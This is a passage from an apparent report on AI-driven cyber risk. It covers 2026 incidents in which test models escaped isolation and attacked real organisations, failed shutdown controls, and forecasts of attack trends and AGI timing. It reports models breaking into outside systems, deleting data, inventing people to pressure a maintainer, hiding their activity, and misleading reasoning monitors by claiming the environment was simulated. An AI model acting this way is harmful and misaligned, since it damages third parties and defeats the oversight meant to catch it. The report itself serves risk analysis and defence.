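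Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. In its technical report, OpenAI admits that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. On 27 June a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity, but staff traced it to a test and decided to let the test continue. In early July the models caused an outage in an internal service. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the models reached the internet.

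Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### Other tests that reached real systems

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its records and found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

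- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside systems, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after failing to find a way to abandon its task. Anthropic didn't discover this until August.

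Scientific American reported a similar case at Meta, in which a testing error gave a model internet access and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company.

AISI's test in late July was different because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

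AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 crossed the line in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The gap probably exaggerates the difference between the models, because the runs weren't independent. One copy of Mythos 5 left public messages and accounts that later copies found and used.

### Intent, skill and weak test security

None of the developers found a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models had been told to hack something and were trying to pass the test. But they were willing to harm outsiders to do it, and there is serious dispute about whether they knew what they were doing.

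Anthropic first said that its cases were closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" combined with recklessness. Opus 4.7 is a simpler case, because it recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

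AISI's test reflects worse on Mythos 5 than Anthropic's own four incidents, in which Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything. In AISI's test, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless when people publicly challenged the suspicious code. AISI's report does not settle how far the model believed it was in a fictional scenario. Some of AISI's instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, which may make models more likely to break rules. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

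Newer models seem better, though not safe. In Anthropic's replication of its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

The incidents are stronger evidence of skill. Hugging Face is a technology company with capable security staff, and the models got into its production systems using flaws nobody had planted for them. This answers the objection to cyber range results that models might succeed only against networks built for testing. The incidents don't show that models can stay hidden, since Hugging Face caught them within days and a maintainer realised that the people Mythos 5 had invented were fake.

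Some of the cases show more about containment than others, because the models reached the internet in different ways. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, told Scientific American that people had grouped together quite different failures. Only OpenAI's models got past a barrier. Anthropic and Meta had left their barriers open by mistake, and AISI had not put one up. The failure they shared, in his view, was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

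Weak test security is therefore the most direct cause, and the easiest to fix. Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But isolation alone wouldn't correct the models' behaviour, and most models eventually have to work on the internet. Serious incidents seem rare. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents involving six runs. That rate isn't very reassuring, though, because Claude may have had no internet access in most of those records.

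### OpenAI's pauses and new controls

In August, OpenAI announced that, to improve its security, it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring to far more training and testing, which adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors.

This didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September a model in training got past a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). The question did little harm, but the failed shutdown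 would have mattered much more if the model had been attacking a hospital.

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, and set out the resulting controls in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), frontier training now runs offline behind three layers of isolation, and teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

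OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and also halts it if the system itself fails. If the alert and the human response took as long as they did in September, the whole process would take about 19 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. That may still be too slow, because AI agents in the PaperCut campaign took full control of a school's network in seven minutes.

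Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can also miss dangerous behaviour. Anthropic tested such monitors and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor as well. Monitors that watched the model's actions and could block them reliably caught this kind of behaviour. OpenAI's system examines both reasoning and actions, so it may be harder to mislead.

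The new isolation also covers only research. When OpenAI's staff start using a model for their own work, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. At that stage, the company relies mainly on filters, monitoring and the model's good behaviour.

In August Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic conceded in a later assessment that testing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, which undermines that argument. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University argues that safety decisions shouldn't depend on a company's voluntary process alone. OpenAI itself now wants governments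 to set security requirements for frontier developers.

### How weak security could bring the danger forward

A developer usually has its most capable model months before anyone else, and tests it with safeguards off. If the model breaks out during that period, there is none of the usual delay before attackers get a new model, and defenders elsewhere have had no chance to use it to prepare. The Hugging Face incident fits this description because the prototype that did most of the damage was never released.

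An escaped agent is easier to stop than a stolen model. OpenAI's models ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could cut them off once it knew they had escaped. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model for years, and a state could run thousands of copies against the same target.

The two dangers are connected, because weak controls inside a company make break-ins easier for both its own models and outside intruders. In July the models also broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They started from inside, as a dishonest employee would, and RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders. Their success is some evidence that this environment fell short of level 3 at the time, though the weights may have had stronger protection. A spy agency with a comparable model would have looked for the weights instead of test answers.

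Better models could make theft easier before developers' security catches up. Dean estimates that a company now at level 3 would not reach level 5 until about December 2027, even if the government treated the work as a top priority. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. If both estimates are right, the first AI that could take over most AI research may exist before its developer can reliably stop the most capable states from stealing it.

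## Forecasts of when the danger peaks and how long it lasts

Most forecasters who have taken a view expect AI to help attackers first and defenders later, but few say when that shift will happen. The forecasts that give dates describe very different events, from better models to long blackouts. Forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to 2050, so the danger could peak before AGI arrives, at about the same time or afterwards.

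### Official forecasts so far

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, rated fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, that means a roughly 25–35% chance. The agency thought skilled people would still have to take part.

In tests, AI models carried out attacks on their own sooner than forecast. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra could take over the Zero Energy network on its own. The forecast still describes criminal attackers fairly well, because in the known attacks people still chose the targets and supervised the work.

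The NCSC was more accurate on other points. It was almost certain that AI would further shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, which had already shrunk to days. It thought AI would mostly improve existing methods of attack, and it found no new weaknesses used in the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026. It saw only a "remote chance", meaning 5% at most, that everyone would have AI defences by 2027, and therefore expected a divide between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that don't.

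*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (March 2026) uses a stricter threshold, AI that can automate a campaign lasting months, and describes this as possible within years. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted about 15 hours, so the forecast is still unresolved.

The best-known official warning is the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies signed on 22 June. It predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and says "The timeline is not years, it is months." It does not forecast damage. CyberScoop, in *Intel agencies*, took the statement to mean that advanced hacking ability would be broadly available to the public within the year, and noted that the agencies cited no classified evidence.

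Both versions came true quickly. GPT-6 Astra appeared 73 days after the statement and beat a test that AISI had expected to last much longer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Claude Mythos 5 at attacking test networks, became free to download 135 days after the statement.

The National Academies' consultation gives no date for the possible shift in advantage from attackers to defenders. It adds that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's hacking ability, so it may be hard to tell when the advantage has shifted. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) quotes Paul England, a co-author of the consultation, as saying that the main task is to "shorten the interval between these two regimes".

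Warnings from the industry are harder to check. In March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cited a source briefed on coming models who said a large-scale attack could happen that year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios in April that a "world-shaking cyberattack" in 2026 was "totally possible", according to Frey (2026). Neither gave a probability or said what would count as such an attack, so almost any outcome would be consistent with their warnings.

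### What forecasting panels count as a disaster

Questions with a deadline and a definition are easier to score. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for a disaster of that size before 2025. Users put the chance at 1%, and it didn't happen. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023) asked whether language models would play an important part in any major attack by the same date. Users gave that almost no chance, and it didn't happen either.

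A later question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), set a much lower bar. It required only a two-hour outage of critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026, though credible reports also had to describe substantial use of AI, and a government or security firm had to link the attack to a state. The final forecast was 4%, and no such attack occurred.

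These forecasters were right, but three events that didn't happen provide little evidence about whether 4% was a better estimate than 15%. The RAND definition would also exclude some serious attacks. For example, the attack that disrupted the European Commission's payroll wouldn't have counted even if it had come before July, because Belgium isn't in the G20 and nobody has publicly blamed a state.

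Long-range forecasts are more worrying. In May and June 2026, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert put it at 62% by 2050 and, if the event happens, gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these gives a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

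The two thresholds in that definition are far apart. An attack on a few hospitals might kill 50 people. To do $100 billion of damage through the American power grid, an attacker would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, according to GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* That is about 17 billion person-hours without power, compared with less than a million in the Russian attack on Ukraine's grid, which cut off a couple of hundred thousand people for four hours. Most of the panel's 16% therefore probably reflects smaller but deadly events, or costly ones that don't involve the grid.

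A separate panel of 272 experts was more pessimistic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they put the chance of a catastrophe from "weapons & cyberattacks" within five years above 10%, even with practical countermeasures. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the panel's definition of a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The "weapons & cyberattacks" category includes much more than hacking, so the panel's estimate can't serve as a forecast for cyberattacks.

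The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which is more useful for judging when the danger might peak:

| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Losses don't peak by 2031 in either forecast. Reported losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The experts expect slower growth than that even if AI progress is "rapid", meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. That seems optimistic, though they gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in that case. Many of them expected AI-assisted deception to drive the losses, so the forecast is as much about fraud as about hacking.

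### Why attackers may gain first

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect defence to win in the long run after a difficult transition. Some security researchers who share this view expect the worst of the transition in 2026 and 2027. They think the huge number of old flaws that AI is now finding is a one-off, and expect attackers to run short of zero-days once defenders have fixed most of these flaws. Until then, the large number of fixes endangers anyone who is late to install them.

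Maschmeyer gives a different reason for the same sequence in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. He argues that attackers have a window because compliance rules that reward paperwork over practical security slow defenders' adoption of AI. He expects the window to close as adoption spreads, and cites Hugging Face's detection of OpenAI's models. But those models were detected because they took so many actions, so a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer.

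His account also allows for one very bad attack late in the window. If defensive AI learns to recognise an attacker's methods from each operation, the attacker may prefer to put everything into a single massive strike before those methods stop working. The number of attacks could then peak before the worst one.

### Why the advantage could last

Some people who expect zero-days to run out think AI-run intrusions will remain a problem for much longer, because intruders will still be able to use stolen passwords and deceive employees, and cheap agents make small victims worth attacking. By one estimate, the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people could rise tenfold or more despite better defences.

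IAPS expects defenders to fall behind because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and face fewer barriers. CNAS (2025) warns that attackers could gain a "decisive and dangerous advantage" unless governments intervene. Both argue for policies to prevent this, so neither treats a lasting advantage as inevitable.

Old systems that rarely or never get updates can also prolong attackers' advantage, as can slow safety checks on software changes in banking, aviation and medicine.

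New code may bring new flaws faster than AI removes old ones. GitHub, which stores code for much of the software industry, began planning for ten times its capacity in October 2025, and by February 2026 expected to need thirty times. If the amount of new code grew tenfold and better checking cut the flaws per line by 80%, the number of new flaws would still double. Checking would have to cut the flaws per line by 90% to keep the number level. A careful company with good tools could plausibly manage that, but a business that publishes AI-written code without an experienced programmer reading it is less likely to.

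### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts of AGI differ in both the event they predict and its timing. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sceptically examines a forecast Anthropic made in 2025. Metaculus collects estimates from about 1,900 people, using a definition of AGI that appears in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* forecasts an "automated coder", an earlier milestone than AGI.

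| Source | Date of forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in Redwood Research | March 2025 | AI equals Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, among other abilities | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | One system passes a two-hour conversation test with hostile judges, among other tests | Median November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036 |
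| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| Brendan Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* | August 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

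The 2050 date is more cautious than it looks. The experts gave only an 80% chance that AGI would arrive by 2100, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Halstead's forecast leans towards an earlier date, because it assumes that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows it down.

The panel's record on recent progress suggests that 2050 is too late. Its experts expected the longest 80% time horizon for software tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18. Anthropic's date may therefore be somewhat early, though it had not yet passed in early December.

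Forecasters also change their minds quickly. FutureSearch found that during 2025 most of the forecasters it tracked moved their AGI dates later, but everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Over a similar period, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It would be unwise to rely on a plan for repairing old systems that works only if AGI arrives after 2040.

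The automated coder may matter more for defence than AGI. Rewriting old programs is mostly coding, so defenders could have plenty of AI labour for it before AI can run a hospital's IT department.

### What abundant expert labour could repair

About 70% of security bugs come from mistakes in how a program handles memory. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these, so translating old code into them would remove a large class of flaws at once. It wouldn't have prevented the flaw in Ferry, though, because Ferry's programmer forgot to check who may open a file, and people can make that mistake in any language.

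Formal verification can deal with such mistakes. Engineers specify exactly what the program must do, for example that nobody can open a file unless its owner has shared it with them. They then write a mathematical proof that the code always meets this specification, and a computer checks every step. Ferry's missing check would have made the proof fail, revealing the flaw before release.

A proof shows only that a program obeys the rule its engineers wrote down, and that rule may be wrong. If Ferry's engineers wrote that any logged-in user may open any file, they could prove that the program obeys this rule, and every other customer could still open the law firm's files. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described, and it can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

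The best-known verified system is seL4, the small core of an operating system. The US defence agency DARPA has used it successfully to build systems that resist hacking. It has about 10,500 lines of code and cost roughly $350–400 a line. The table applies the higher figure to larger systems and adds an invented case in which AI makes the work a thousand times cheaper:

| Software | Lines of code | Cost at $400 a line | Cost if AI makes it 1,000 times cheaper |
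|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,500 | $4.2 million | $4,200 |
| Linux kernel | 40 million | $16 billion | $16 million |
| Core of a full Linux system | 250 million (rough estimate) | $100 billion | $100 million |
| All the world's software | 500 billion (guess) | $200 trillion | $200 billion |

The real costs could be higher, because the difficulty of verification seems to grow faster than the length of the program. But the table also shows how much these costs depend on the price of expert work. Verifying the Linux kernel would be a national project at human prices, but one large technology company could pay for it at a thousandth of the price. Models already solve open mathematical problems, which is a good sign for their ability to write proofs, although someone still has to decide what a program should do.

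### Whether five years could be enough

One optimistic view is that within five years, most people running a country could no longer need to worry about hacking. Its supporters call this possible but not probable. Their best evidence comes from consumer devices. Twenty-five years ago, hobbyists broke the locks on almost every games console and phone, but nobody appears to have published a complete way to unlock an iPhone 14 or 15 running iOS 17 or 18, or the Xbox Series X, which went on sale in 2020.

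Sceptics reply that companies sell governments ways into iPhones, and that states may never have tried very hard to break into an Xbox. They also point out that decades of essential software is written in memory-unsafe languages, and that AI has only just found some flaws dating from the 1990s. One sceptic guessed that rewriting everything in Rust might cost over a trillion dollars or take decades, and would still leave the 30% of bugs unrelated to memory.

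The two sides are partly talking about different things. Apple and Microsoft control the hardware, operating system and updates for their own devices, and have plenty of money to protect them. The consoles and phones show that a rich company can make a new product very hard to break into, but they are little evidence of how well a town council can protect software from a dozen suppliers on machines of different ages.

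The sceptics' cost estimates are easier to dispute, since they rely mainly on what human programmers charge. Defenders also don't need to rewrite everything. They could start with a verified core like seL4 and add verified software for networking and encryption, which would give makers of cheap connected devices a secure base. Five years might be enough to build this.

It's much less likely to be enough for equipment already in use. If a water company replaces 5% of its pump controllers each year, three-quarters of the old ones will still be in use after five years. AGI could design a better controller in an afternoon, but factories have to make it, engineers have to install it without interrupting the water supply, and customers or taxpayers have to pay for it. Software can't fix some hardware flaws, so a machine may need replacing even if its software is perfect.

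Institutions can be as slow to change as hardware. A regulator may want months of evidence before it lets a hospital change the software in an infusion pump. AI could produce the tests and paperwork much faster, but a person or committee still has to accept them. Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote the Academies' consultation, told Galvin that security will keep getting less attention than new capabilities unless incentives change. Cheap expert labour doesn't change those incentives by itself. Ferry's maker could have the best security tools and still assign its programmers to new features if customers pay for those.

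### Before, with or after AGI

The danger peaks when the fall in vulnerability begins to outweigh the growth in attempted attacks. Suppose the number of successful attacks depends only on the number of attempts and the share of systems that are vulnerable. If attempts grow by 50% a year and the vulnerable share shrinks by 20%, successful attacks still rise by 20% a year (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). With attempts growing at that rate, successful attacks fall only if the vulnerable share shrinks by more than a third each year.

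The danger can peak before AGI only if today's models, or an automated coder, remove most old flaws from widely used programs while AGI is still some years away. Users would also have to install the fixes quickly, and developers would have to check new code for flaws before releasing it. Browsers and phones that update themselves could meet these conditions by around 2030, in time for the Metaculus median forecast for AGI. If AGI arrives in 2027, even these may not meet them in time.

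The danger would peak when AGI arrived if attackers got it at almost the same time as defenders and much of the old code was still in use. Theft of the kind the AI 2027 security forecast expected would give attackers such early access. Attempted attacks would jump at once, but so would the labour available for repairs, so the danger could fall again fairly soon wherever software alone was the problem.

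After AGI, the danger could keep rising for systems that expert labour can't quickly repair. If attempts on the water company's controllers grew by 50% a year while it replaced 5% of them each year, successful attacks would rise by about 43% a year. Attackers might also get AGI later than defenders. Open-weight models currently match closed ones at hacking after four to seven months, which is long enough to patch a browser but not to rebuild a waterworks. The company could still make the danger peak sooner by disconnecting the controllers from the internet, which requires neither AGI nor new equipment.
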